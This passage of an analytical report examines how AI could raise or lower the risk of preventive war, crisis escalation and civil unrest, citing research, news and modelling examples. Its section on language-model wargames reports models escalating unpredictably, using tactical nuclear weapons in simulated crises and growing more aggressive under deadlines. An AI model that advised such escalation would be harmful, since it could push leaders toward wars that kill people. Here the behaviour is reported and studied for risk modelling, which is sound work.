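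*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) gives some evidence for this. It reports on RAND exercises in which participants advised the American government on how to respond to the development of an AGI. Those who believed that AGI gave an advantage to whoever got it first recommended more aggressive responses, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. All of them faced the same scenario, so the difference came from their beliefs. But an exercise has none of the consequences of a real war, so participants may have been bolder than a president would be.

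Leaders can also underestimate a coming shift in power. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more doubtful than Americans that today's methods will lead to superintelligence. If they are mistaken, China may not react until it is too late. A model that assumes leaders have accurate foresight would predict a preventive war in that case, but the real outcome would be a sudden shift in power without war.

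### Can a state promise restraint?

If fear of what a rival will do with AGI causes the attack, the rival could try to remove the fear. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. The difficulty is that it would have to make the promise now and keep it after AI had made it far stronger. They describe two versions of this problem:

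- The power shift problem: penalties that look large today may be trivial to a country with a decisive advantage.
- The type shift problem: the people in power may change, or the same people may become more aggressive once they can easily get their way.

In the bargaining example, suppose the rising state promises to keep splitting the benefits equally after its rival's share has fallen to 0.2. Breaking the promise would gain the rising state at least 0.3 a year, worth 3 over time. To make the promise credible, the penalty for breaking it would have to exceed that amount, which is nearly a third of everything at stake. Embarrassment over a broken promise is unlikely to be that large a penalty. Patell and Guest observe that American voters might not even object if breaking the promise seemed to benefit the United States.

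Measures that make it hard to break the promise at all, which Patell and Guest call foreclosure guarantees, are more promising. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that govern how its AI systems behave, or use hardware that prevents them from having certain capabilities. Delaney suggests that an AI could also be required to block any attempt to build a successor without this safeguard, but doubts that the United States would restrict itself so tightly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) mentions that AGI might itself enable countries to make binding commitments. That would solve the underlying problem, but the promise has to be credible before AGI arrives, because that is when the other side would attack.

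Restraint is easier to demonstrate if the rival is uncertain to begin with. A rival has reason to attack only if it believes that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, and that the United States would use it to destroy its rivals. If Chinese leaders gave each of these a 70% probability, given the ones before, the chance of all three would be 34%, above the 22% threshold in the example. If reassurance cut only the third probability to 40%, the chance of all three would fall to 20%, and they would not attack. Patell and Guest add that the promise of restraint may not have to last forever, because if China expects to catch up, it needs to trust the United States only until then.

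Private companies complicate any government promise to reassure rivals, because they, rather than the government, are building the most advanced American systems. Patell and Guest cite evidence that Chinese military researchers saw AlphaGo, the Go-playing system built by Google DeepMind, as an extension of American state power. A government's promise might therefore reassure nobody if the companies seemed to be advancing rapidly.

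Some RAND researchers would rely less on promises. Mazarr wants the United States and China to pledge not to attack each other's AI projects, but puts most emphasis on making society and AI infrastructure resilient enough that no attack would be worthwhile. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience over racing or slowing down. In the bargaining model, resilience keeps d2 from falling far, so it works even if neither side trusts the other. But it is slow to build, which is a disadvantage if AGI is close.

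### The evidence in late 2026

Recent forecasts suggest that AGI may be close. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its forecasts. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all the forecasters now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress. Kreps assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expected computers to do almost all valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. The new forecasts are much closer to Brundage's and leave little time to build resilience or trust.

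The leaders' advantage nevertheless looks small. In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* put the best open-weight model, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run, about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. If that gap and the current pace of progress hold, no state will have a monopoly for long, and a rival's share should fall by closer to 0.05 than to 0.3.

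But the same three-month lead could matter much more if AI speeds up AI research. At ten times the current pace, it would be worth two and a half years of today's progress. The comparison also leaves out companies' unreleased models, and a state with fewer chips might not be able to use an equally good model on the same scale. A short lead could also be dangerous, because a state that expected its monopoly to last only three months would have to use it within that time or lose the chance.

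American leaders' beliefs are mixed. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which implies a large advantage for the winner, and his claim that the United States leads China and will stay ahead. A leader confident of staying ahead has little reason to attack, but such statements could convince Chinese leaders that losing the race would be a disaster.

China's government has not yet behaved as if it believed this. Rendall and colleagues judged in October 2026 that China did not appear determined to race to superintelligence. Earlier that year, Mazarr found that most reports described Chinese experts as expecting a gradual competition, in which using AI across the economy matters as much as having the best model. These are outsiders' readings of a secretive government, and they could quickly become outdated if a single American breakthrough changed minds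 in China.

For now, the evidence supports a hazard of preventive war close to the baseline, with π well below the level at which an attack is worthwhile. A scenario can keep the hazard there in years when the leading states are only a few months apart. It should raise the hazard in any year when one state pulls clearly ahead and its rival notices. It should also raise the hazard that the leader attacks when its rivals start to catch up. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to model the race as a series of moves by the United States and China, and a scenario model could use a similar structure to determine when the hazard rises.

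## How AI advice, speed and error affect escalation

A state can also end up in a war it never planned because its leaders misread a rival, act on a false report or have too little time to check it. In a typical crisis, officials receive a warning, assess it, draw up options, decide, and signal their next move to the rival. AI can affect each of these steps, and it can calm a crisis or make it worse.

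### A crisis step by step

Warnings come from people and software monitoring satellite images, radar and intercepted messages. AI can search far more of this material than people can, so it should miss fewer real threats. But real threats are rare, so even very accurate software produces mostly false alarms. Suppose, with invented figures, that one cargo ship in 10,000 carries parts for a nuclear weapon, and that a system flags 99% of those ships and 1% of all the others. Among a million ships, it would correctly flag 99 and wrongly flag 9,999, so a flagged ship would have about a 1% chance of carrying the parts. An officer who knew only that the system was 99% accurate could easily assume the chance was 99%.

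AI can then help analysts assess the warning by comparing it with years of past cases and suggesting innocent explanations. However, AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) points out that the civilian language models now entering military systems were trained mostly on the open internet, and that data from past wars are a poor guide to new ones. Rivals can also plant false evidence. AI-generated forgeries have already misled heads of state, and American and Pakistani leaders have spread AI-generated images online.

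AI could suggest a compromise to officials that a tired staff would overlook. It could also make them more likely to choose force, because software might finish a strike plan in minutes, while a diplomatic plan depends on how the other side responds, and leaders tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, many of the most dangerous proposals came in the first days, and American officials had time to discard them.

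Leaders have much less time to decide about nuclear weapons. According to AI Frontiers, officials traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming strike and weigh a response. Boost-glide weapons, which use AI-enabled guidance to manoeuvre around sensors and defences, could cut this to less than ten minutes. AI could also give leaders more time to think by speeding up analysis. For example, if officials have 20 minutes and analysis takes 12, leaders have 8 minutes to think. Software that did the analysis in 2 minutes would leave them 18, but only 6 if a rival's new missiles cut the total to 8.

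The last step is to signal to the rival. When a fleet moves slowly towards a coast, both sides know how to read the signal and have days to respond. Automated systems could react to each other before anyone had worked out what either side meant. States also keep the abilities of their military AI secret, so rival systems will probably first interact in a real crisis. But a government could also use AI to check how a message might sound to foreign officials before sending it.

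### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military nearly acted on a false American intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed the episode on CNN in September, citing four anonymous sources.

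*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how the error spread. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI to rewrite this conclusion as a formal report, which went out to other parts of the military. The report's familiar format apparently made it look like ordinary intelligence work.

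The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that armed troops were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found a chatbot's mistake and called off the boarding. The ship continued its voyage.

CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not specify the destination either. No one has publicly explained what made officials recheck the intelligence. This last gap matters most to a modeller, because a routine check would stop most errors of this kind, while one officer's lucky suspicion would stop few.

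The many news stories about the incident all rely on CNN's four sources, so they do not confirm it independently. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that three senior Democratic senators asked for inspectors general to investigate, but their letter also relied on press accounts.

One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war", but a case from 1993 suggests some caution about this. American intelligence claimed that a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After a weeks-long stand-off, China agreed to a search in a Saudi port, which found no such chemicals, and no fighting followed. Intelligence agencies could make this kind of mistake long before chatbots, and a search need not lead to violence. But in 2026 American troops would have boarded by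 force in the middle of a war, and China's military is far stronger than it was in 1993.

To estimate the yearly risk from such errors, a modeller needs to know how often they happen. The Maritime Executive reports that, according to CNN's sources, comparable errors had occurred before, but nobody has published a count. As an invented example, suppose ten false reports reach commanders each year, checks miss 5% of them, and acting on a false report has a 1% chance of causing a conflict. The yearly risk would be 10 × 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.5%.

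AI could make each report more reliable and still increase this risk. If it halved the error rate but let analysts write ten times as many reports, the number of false ones would rise fivefold, and the risk would rise to about 2.5%. There would also be ten times as many reports to check, so a larger share of the false ones might be missed.

### Why a human in the loop is not enough

A system has a "human in the loop" if a person must approve its output before anything happens. The false report about the ship passed through several people, including the analyst who wrote it and the commanders who planned the boarding. They may have shown automation bias, which Erskine and Miller define as the human tendency to trust, accept and follow computer-generated outputs.

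Automation bias can lead people to follow a computer's bad advice or overlook a problem it did not flag. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports both errors among volunteers who monitored instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that was usually right, and others had none. Those with the aid missed more of the events it did not flag, and they followed its wrong recommendations even when reliable instruments in front of them showed otherwise.

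Training helps people use AI advice well, but knowing a little about AI may be worse than knowing nothing. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from an AI or a human. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with some knowledge were the most prone to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. An army that adopts AI quickly will have many people with enough experience of AI to trust it too much.

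Chatbots could make the problem worse because their answers read like the work of a careful person. Erskine and Miller warn that leaders may mistake statistical predictions for reasoned judgements and defer to them. In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, Keating (2026) quotes Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who now runs wargames at Stanford University. Schneider recalls that bad intelligence officers always failed to question their data, and says AI makes it easier for them to be confident and harder for anyone to see where the data came from.

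Human review works best when the reviewer has evidence that the AI did not supply. Suppose AI makes a serious error in 5% of reports. If a reviewer checks the original intelligence and catches 90% of these errors, 0.5% of all reports will still contain one. If the reviewer reads only the finished report and catches 20%, the figure is 4%. A second reader helps little if both find the same false statement convincing. In the ship incident, three or more people could have read the report without noticing anything wrong, and checking the underlying intelligence revealed the error.

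Checking the targets an AI system suggests takes time. The Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* reported that soldiers often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system that picked out suspected Hamas members in Gaza, even though up to 10% of its identifications were wrong. On the first day of the Iran war, American forces used the Maven targeting system to help strike 1,000 targets. A single team reviewing that many targets over 24 hours without a break would have about 86 seconds for each.

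One of those strikes hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Keating attributes the strike to data that was probably out of date. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials and others who blame people instead. Both could be right, since people have to keep the data current and AI-assisted speed leaves them less chance to notice when it is out of date. These cases concern targeting in a war that had already begun, so they are only indirect evidence about how wars start.

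After the Minab strike, Palantir, which makes Maven, changed the system to recheck the underlying intelligence before recommending a target. Armies could also label every AI-generated claim in a report and require a fresh look at the original sources before any operation against a nuclear-armed state. As of September 2026, the American military had no single standard for verifying AI-generated information, according to the CNN report. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Pentagon office overseeing the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026.

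### Language models in wargames

Several researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries to see whether they escalate. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes games in which eight copies of the same model each led a country for 14 simulated days. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in three starting situations, with ten runs of each combination. All five models escalated at times in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to build up arms but rarely launched nuclear strikes.

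These games had no human players for comparison. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave a fictional US-China crisis to 214 national security experts and to language models from OpenAI. The models' choices were broadly similar to the experts' but could be more aggressive, and the results depended on the model and the instructions. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change their choices, so the models were a poor substitute for real people with differing views.

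It is hard to tell what caused a particular choice in a long game, so Chupilkin (2025), in *The Prompt War*, asked for a single decision. Chupilkin told GPT-4o mini that it led a nuclear-armed country with a plan to attack, and asked it for a score from 0 to 100 for whether to invade. The prompts varied seven facts, each with two settings, such as a chance of victory of at least 70% or at most 30%, which made 128 combinations. Running each combination 100 times in each of five scenarios produced 64,000 answers.

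The average score was 35. High domestic support raised it by 26 points and a good chance of victory by 23. International condemnation lowered it by 9, heavy military deaths by 8, economic damage by 7 and heavy civilian deaths by 6. Together, these four consequences lowered the score by about 29 points, much less than the 48 points that support and likely victory added. They lowered it more when domestic support was high, perhaps because the score was already near the bottom when support was low.

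The highest average, 43, came from a scenario about defending an island from invasion by a neighbour. This result is hard to interpret because the question printed for all the scenarios is whether to invade "Country B", which in this scenario is the island.

Chupilkin repeated one scenario, a war over spheres of influence, with four other models. The table gives the average score and the number of points that each fact added or removed.

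| Model | Average score | Likely victory | Domestic support | International condemnation | Closing window of opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 32.7 | +24.9 | +26.4 | −8.5 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4o | 2.1 | +1.6 | +1.0 | −2.3 | +1.7 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 26.5 | +3.9 | +6.2 | −9.6 | −0.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39.1 | −7.7 | +18.7 | −7.6 | +19.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.6 | +9.4 | +13.5 | −6.6 | +1.8 |

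The differences between models look more important than their similarities, although Chupilkin calls the results "remarkably consistent". Replacing GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the average score for willingness to invade by 37 points, more than any single fact about the crisis raised it for any model. A good chance of victory even made Claude 3.5 Sonnet less willing to invade. A closing window of opportunity, the main reason for preventive war, raised its score by 19 points but had little or no effect on the other models. A defence ministry that changed its software supplier could therefore get different advice about the same crisis. Newer models have since replaced all five, and their scores could differ too.

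Kenneth Payne of King's College London used more recent models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and an action. The signal and action did not have to match, so a model could bluff.

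In 20 of this study's 21 games (95%), a model used at least one tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller type meant for the battlefield. News reports focused on this figure and, like AI Frontiers, said the models used nuclear weapons 95% of the time, but most individual decisions were not nuclear. Large strategic attacks, such as those on cities, were rare. But no model ever gave in or withdrew, even when losing, and threats provoked counter-escalation more often than concessions. GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained in games without a fixed end and became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

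Modellers should not use the 95% as a probability of nuclear war, because the games began in severe crises between nuclear powers, which are rare in reality, and no real cities or careers were at stake. The models may also have treated the exercise as fiction, since they were trained on many stories in which such crises end badly. Only *Human vs. Machine* compared models with human players, so the other experiments cannot show whether people would have done better in the same game.

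The experiments are more informative about what changes a model's advice. If deadlines make an AI adviser more aggressive, it will be least reliable when leaders have the least time to question it. Its advice still affects escalation only if it persuades leaders. If the advice raised the chance that they choose force in a given crisis from 10% to 12%, the multiplier for that step would be 1.2, however violent the model was when it played alone.

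### Who decides on nuclear launch

Governments say they will not let AI launch nuclear weapons. An American defence law for 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, and Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch. AI Frontiers expects these promises to last because political leaders do not want to give up the most important decision they could ever make. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a launch. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's army found none for nuclear decisions. There are also no data from past nuclear wars for training an AI to fight one.

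The argument is convincing for normal times, but fear of a surprise attack could change leaders' minds. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automatic system for ordering retaliation if an attack killed the leadership. According to Soviet accounts, a small crew still had to approve the launch. A government that expected only a few minutes' warning might again want a system that could act without its leaders.

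The promises also cover only the last step of a crisis. A president who would never ask a chatbot whether to launch might still read a briefing that a chatbot helped write. The president might not know this, just as the commanders who prepared to board the Chinese ship apparently did not know how the analyst had identified the cargo.

Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a missile warning to be false in 1983, is the usual example of why humans should stay in charge. He doubted the alarm partly because it showed only a handful of missiles, when a real first strike would have involved far more. An officer today might receive a warning from an AI system that came with a fluent explanation for the small number. Keeping a person in Petrov's role would help only if that person had other evidence and enough time to use it.

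Modelers can set the probability that an AI launches nuclear weapons without human approval very close to zero. They should represent AI's main effect as changes in the probability that leaders receive a false warning and the probability that they act on it before anyone discovers the mistake.

### When better forecasts make peace easier

The same tools could prevent wars that arise from private information, by bringing two rivals' estimates of who would win closer together. *AI Prediction Services and Risks of War*, a paper from a summer research project at Stanford, examines this possibility and cites Early and Gartzke's finding that states with reconnaissance satellites are significantly less likely to be involved in military disputes with many casualties. Satellites may not explain all of this difference, because the states that own them are mostly rich and powerful, and rivals have other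 reasons not to attack them.

AI is already making armies easier to watch. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the Chinese company MizarVision claims to have located American weapons in the Middle East before the 2026 war with Iran, and to have tracked the military build-up months before the capture of Venezuela's president. The company does not disclose its data sources. If its claims are true, large surprise attacks are becoming harder to prepare. But an enemy can also use such information to choose targets. Schuler reports that Anthropic stopped an Iran-linked user who had used its Claude models to compile targeting data on American naval forces.

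Forecasts of other states' decisions are harder to judge. Fortune (2024) reports that Rhombus Power, an American contractor, used generative AI to predict Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months ahead, with 80% certainty. One correct forecast is weak evidence of reliability unless we also know how often the system predicted invasions that never happened. Even a correct forecast may not prevent a war. American officials publicly warned of the invasion for weeks, but this did not change Russia's apparent belief that it would win quickly.

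A forecast can prevent a war only if it changes the minds of the people who might start it. In the earlier example of private information, state A put its chance of winning at 0.6 and state B put A's chance at 0.3, too far apart for a settlement when war would inflict losses of 0.1 on each side. Suppose each figure came from that state's own AI system, and the two states now exchange forecasts and each gives a weight w to the other's figure. A's estimate falls to 0.6 − 0.3w and B's rises to 0.3 + 0.3w, so the gap narrows to 0.3 − 0.6w. A settlement is possible if the gap is no more than their combined losses of 0.2, which requires w to be at least one sixth. If only B adjusts its estimate, it has to give A's figure a weight of at least one third.

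Even this modest amount of trust may be hard to get, because A has a reason to publish a forecast that makes A look stronger. B knows this and may give the forecast no weight. *AI Prediction Services and Risks of War* suggests that rivals might each run a national forecasting system and hold on to conflicting results, much as governments and parties disagreed over models of the pandemic. A forecast is also easier to dismiss when people cannot see how the system reached it.

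Rivals may find it easier to agree on facts that both can check. If A says it has withdrawn its missiles from a border, AI could compare satellite images from before and after, and B could run its own software on the same images. They would need a way to show that the images were genuine, since AI can also forge them. In the search of the *Yinhe*, both governments similarly accepted an inspection that did not depend on American intelligence being right.

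Cheaper monitoring could also allow agreements that are now too risky. States could sign short agreements, check compliance continuously and renegotiate as conditions changed. A suspicious state could join on poor terms and earn better ones by keeping its promises. AI could suggest side payments. It could also help leaders predict how their own public would react to a concession, so that they could bargain privately without making threats they would later feel obliged to carry out. Governments might be slow to adopt any of this. *AI Prediction Services and Risks of War* doubts that international officials have much personal incentive to replace institutions that work badly.

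A state that benefits from uncertainty can also make itself harder to predict by hiding new weapons, varying its plans at random or feeding false data to its rival's systems. The Stanford project therefore expects better prediction to reduce the risk of war mostly between a great power and a much weaker state, because the weaker state is less able to hide. It expects little change between two great powers. Even the reduction between unequal rivals is uncertain, since the great power might use its better information to attack more easily.

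A forecast cannot prevent a war that leaders want for other reasons. A reader of the Stanford project objected that a dictator might start a war to suppress dissent at home and benefit even from losing it. An accurate prediction of defeat would not deter such a leader. A modeller should therefore give AI forecasting a multiplier below 1 only when both states have the tools, accept at least some of the same evidence, and would prefer a settlement to a war.

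## How AI could cause or spread civil unrest

A leader who starts a war to suppress dissent must already be facing some, and AI could affect how much. Unrest usually needs a grievance, some ability to organise, and a trigger that brings many people out at once. As an invented example, suppose a country has a serious grievance in 40% of years, people can organise in a quarter of those years, and a trigger then comes one time in five. Major unrest would begin in 2% of years (0.4 × 0.25 × 0.2). If AI put enough people out of work to raise the share of years with a serious grievance to 60%, major unrest would begin in 3% of years. If nobody could organise, the rate would stay at zero despite the same job losses.

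### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Some of the best evidence that machines can cause unrest comes from rural England. Farm labourers there earned up to half their winter income by beating grain from its husks by hand. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, so farmers needed far fewer workers. In the Swing riots of 1830–32, labourers and craftsmen broke machines, burned property and attacked local authorities in more than 3,000 incidents. The army eventually restored order, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

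In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) used newspaper advertisements and farm surveys to locate threshing machines across 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 13.6% of the parishes without a recorded machine and 26.1% of those with one. This comparison may understate the machines' effect if farmers avoided buying them where labourers were already angry, or overstate it if something else encouraged both machines and riots.

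To get around this, Caprettini and Voth compared parishes by soil type. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with more clay therefore had fewer machines, for a reason unrelated to their labourers' discontent. They also had fewer riots in 1830–32, although they had seen no less unrest than other parishes before 1830.

Each recorded machine was associated with about 0.4 extra riots in the simple comparison, but about 6.5 in the estimate based on soil. The larger figure is hard to interpret as the effect of a single machine because the records missed most machines. Rioters attacked threshers in 320 parishes, but advertisements mentioned a thresher in only 36 of them. Each recorded machine therefore represents several unrecorded ones. For a modeller, the rough doubling in the share of parishes with riots is more useful than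 the 6.5 figure.

Even the doubling describes only where riots broke out once a wave had begun, not how likely the wave was. Farmers had been buying threshing machines in growing numbers since about 1810, but the riots came twenty years later, when a poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium helped set them off. In the American Economic Association's *Kill the machines* (2020), Voth compares the riots to a wildfire, which needs dry wood as well as a spark.

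In the half of parishes closest to a manufacturing centre, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the other half, probably because labourers could move to the towns for work. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which labourers used to keep animals. Caprettini and Voth call these results suggestive, since they could not use the soil method on smaller groups of parishes. Even so, these findings give modellers a reason to make the effect of AI job losses depend on what other means of support people have.

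### Budget cuts and voting

AI could also create a grievance by straining government budgets. Many governments rely on taxing wages. If AI shifted income from wages to profits and governments failed to tax the profits instead, they would have to borrow or cut spending.

Ponticelli and Voth, in *Austerity and anarchy*, counted demonstrations, riots, general strikes, political assassinations and attempted revolutions in 24 European countries from 1919 to 2008. Countries had fewer than 1.4 such events a year when they were raising government spending, 2.7 when they cut it by more than 3% of national income, and about four when they cut it by at least 5%. After allowing for economic growth and other differences, they found that an extra cut of 2.5% of national income was associated with 0.16 more events per 10 million people, an increase of about 22% relative to the average.

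Recessions can cause both cuts and protests, so Ponticelli and Voth also estimated the effect using only the part of each country's cuts that they could predict from its neighbours' budgets the year before. By this estimate, the same extra cut added 1.7 events, which would more than triple the average. Ponticelli and Voth controlled for the neighbours' growth, but a regional slump could still affect both the neighbours' budgets and local protests. The gap between 22% and a tripling roughly shows how uncertain the size of the effect is. The effect appeared only in democracies, perhaps because autocracies repress protests before they grow.

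Angry workers can also vote instead of rioting. In *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) found that people more exposed to robots in 13 countries were more likely to support the radical right. They estimated each person's exposure from the work that person would probably have done before automation, how easily machines could do that work, and how fast the country was installing robots. *Technological vulnerability among the higher educated* extends this research to educated people who feel threatened by technology, a group more exposed to language models than to robots.

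It is unclear what such votes imply for unrest. In an earlier working paper, Anelli and the same co-authors found that exposure to robots lowered satisfaction with democracy, which might encourage protest, but also lowered people's confidence that they could influence politics, which might discourage it. A modeller should therefore not estimate the number of riots from a rise in radical-right votes.

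### AI and jobs in 2026

So far AI has harmed workers more gradually than threshing machines did. In the United States, unemployment has risen more since late 2022 in occupations whose tasks AI is better able to do, especially among young people. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) shows that workers in these occupations are taking longer to find new jobs but are not losing their jobs any faster. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) likewise suggests that AI may be slowing hiring instead of raising unemployment.

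AI is only part of the reason job-finding has fallen since mid-2023. *Aggregate or Structural?* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026) attributes roughly half of the fall to workers with little exposure to AI. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant increase in unemployment among new graduates in summer 2026, either over earlier summers or relative to older graduates.

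Layoffs that companies blame on AI are also still few. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, cites a Goldman Sachs count of about 1,200 in October 2026 and 208,000 since May 2023. That is an average of about 5,000 a month, while US employers normally lay off or dismiss well over a million people a month.

Slow hiring is probably less likely to cause unrest than mass layoffs. Threshing machines took away the winter income of many people in the same village, who knew each other and could see the machines. A graduate who sends out 200 applications instead of 50 doesn't have neighbours in the same position and can't be sure that AI is to blame. The risk of unrest could rise quickly if a large employer in a single town replaced most of its staff with AI.

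Public opinion has moved faster than employment. TechEquity's *AI & Jobs* reports polling in which the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. The share of young people who are angry about AI rose nine points to 31%.

Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Those who expected AI to damage jobs in their industry were more pessimistic about politics and more inclined to see the system as "rigged". This link was strongest among people who valued their work for its purpose, companionship or status. The survey cannot establish that these expectations cause political pessimism, because pessimists may expect the worst of both AI and politics. If the expectations do cause anger, people could become angry years before jobs are lost.

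### Protests against AI

Much of the organised opposition to AI concerns data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. On 18 July 2026 opponents held 142 protests in 42 American states, according to Reuters' *Data Center Opponents Stage 142 Protests Across 42 States* (2026). HumansFirst, a group co-founded by a former leader of the right-wing Tea Party movement, coordinated the protests. Gizmodo's *75 data center projects were disrupted in the first quarter of 2026* reports that 49 states now have local opposition groups.

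ACLED's *United States and Canada* attributes these demonstrations to grassroots concerns about the local effects of data centres. They are still much smaller than the "No Kings" protests. They may stay peaceful partly because residents who can stop a project at a planning meeting have less reason to attack it.

Some opponents have used threats or violence. ACLED's *United States and Canada Overview* (2026) links the dispute over data centres to violence against a public official in April. Gliha and Freeman (2026) describe threats against local officials and arrests of residents at public meetings in *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats*. *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that protesters wrecked an AI laboratory and left graffiti urging people to burn data centres. Police in the Netherlands arrested hundreds after a protest at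 a Microsoft site turned violent, according to Tom's Hardware (*Hundreds arrested after Microsoft data center protest turns violent*).

Arrests are a poor measure of violence, because police also arrest people for trespassing or interrupting a meeting. They may also monitor people who have done neither. Sledge and Biddle (2026), in *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI*, found that police were searching social media for posts against data centres.

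*Why do we need social singularity? (2026)* describes a possible larger conflict between "AI-loyalists", who benefit from the technology, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or control over their lives. It argues that today's protests are too small to halt the spread of AI but could grow by combining with other grievances. The campaign against data centres offers some support for this, because it has drawn in people who worry about their surroundings or their liberty, whether or not AI threatens their jobs.

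### Phones, chatbots and the ability to organise

Before joining a protest, most people want to know whether others will come. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed that a small difference in how many others people wait for can determine whether a riot spreads. In his example, one person in a crowd of 100 will riot whatever happens, another will join once one person is rioting, another once two are, and so on up to 99, so everyone ends up rioting. If the person who needed one companion is replaced by somebody who needs two, the instigator riots alone, although the crowd is almost exactly as angry as before. A tool that makes people slightly readier to join, or leads them to expect a bigger crowd, could therefore have a large effect or none.

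Mobile phones are such a tool. Manacorda and Tesei (2020), in *Liberation Technology*, followed the spread of phone coverage and protest across Africa from 1998 to 2012. Coverage might have spread faster in places that were changing in other ways, so they isolated the effect of phones using differences in how often lightning strikes, since lightning makes phone networks harder to maintain. Phones led to more protest during economic downturns but not in good times. They seemed to do this both by informing people about the economy and by making them respond more to what their neighbours did. Ponticelli and Voth similarly found that budget cuts caused more unrest in countries with more phones per person. A model should therefore multiply grievance by the ability to organise, as in the example above, instead of adding the two.

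Protesters have begun to use AI, but nobody has measured whether it increases turnout. During Kenya's 2024 protests against a tax bill, a developer built a chatbot called Finance Bill GPT that answered questions about the bill. It made the long bill easier to understand, which could strengthen people's grievances as well as help them organise. In Nepal in 2025, young protesters used Discord, an ordinary chat service, to debate who should lead an interim government. AI is likely to have a smaller effect than mobile phones had in Africa, because phones gave many Africans their first quick way to reach people at a distance, while AI adds to tools that most protesters already have.

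AI can also confuse a protest movement. During protests in Los Angeles in June 2025, people asked chatbots to check genuine photographs of National Guard troops sleeping on floors, and some chatbots wrongly said the photographs were from Afghanistan. An opponent could use AI to flood a group with messages about false meeting places or invented quarrels. Organisers who verify messages in person would be less affected, but they would lose some of the speed of organising by phone.

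The events that trigger unrest need not involve advanced technology. In Greece, a fatal train crash in 2023 led to large demonstrations on its second anniversary, and European Democracy Hub reports that more followed on the third. An anniversary makes it easier to coordinate a protest because everyone knows the date in advance. But AI could create false triggers, such as a fake recording of a politician or a fake video of a police killing.

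In 2024, a false claim triggered riots in many English towns. After the murder of three girls in Southport, social media users spread the claim that the attacker was an asylum seeker. Far-right accounts also shared AI-generated images of menacing Muslim men. These images are weak evidence that AI caused the riots, because the false claim could spread without AI. But they show how easily people can use AI to add to a rumour while it is still spreading.

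### Can AI persuade people to revolt?

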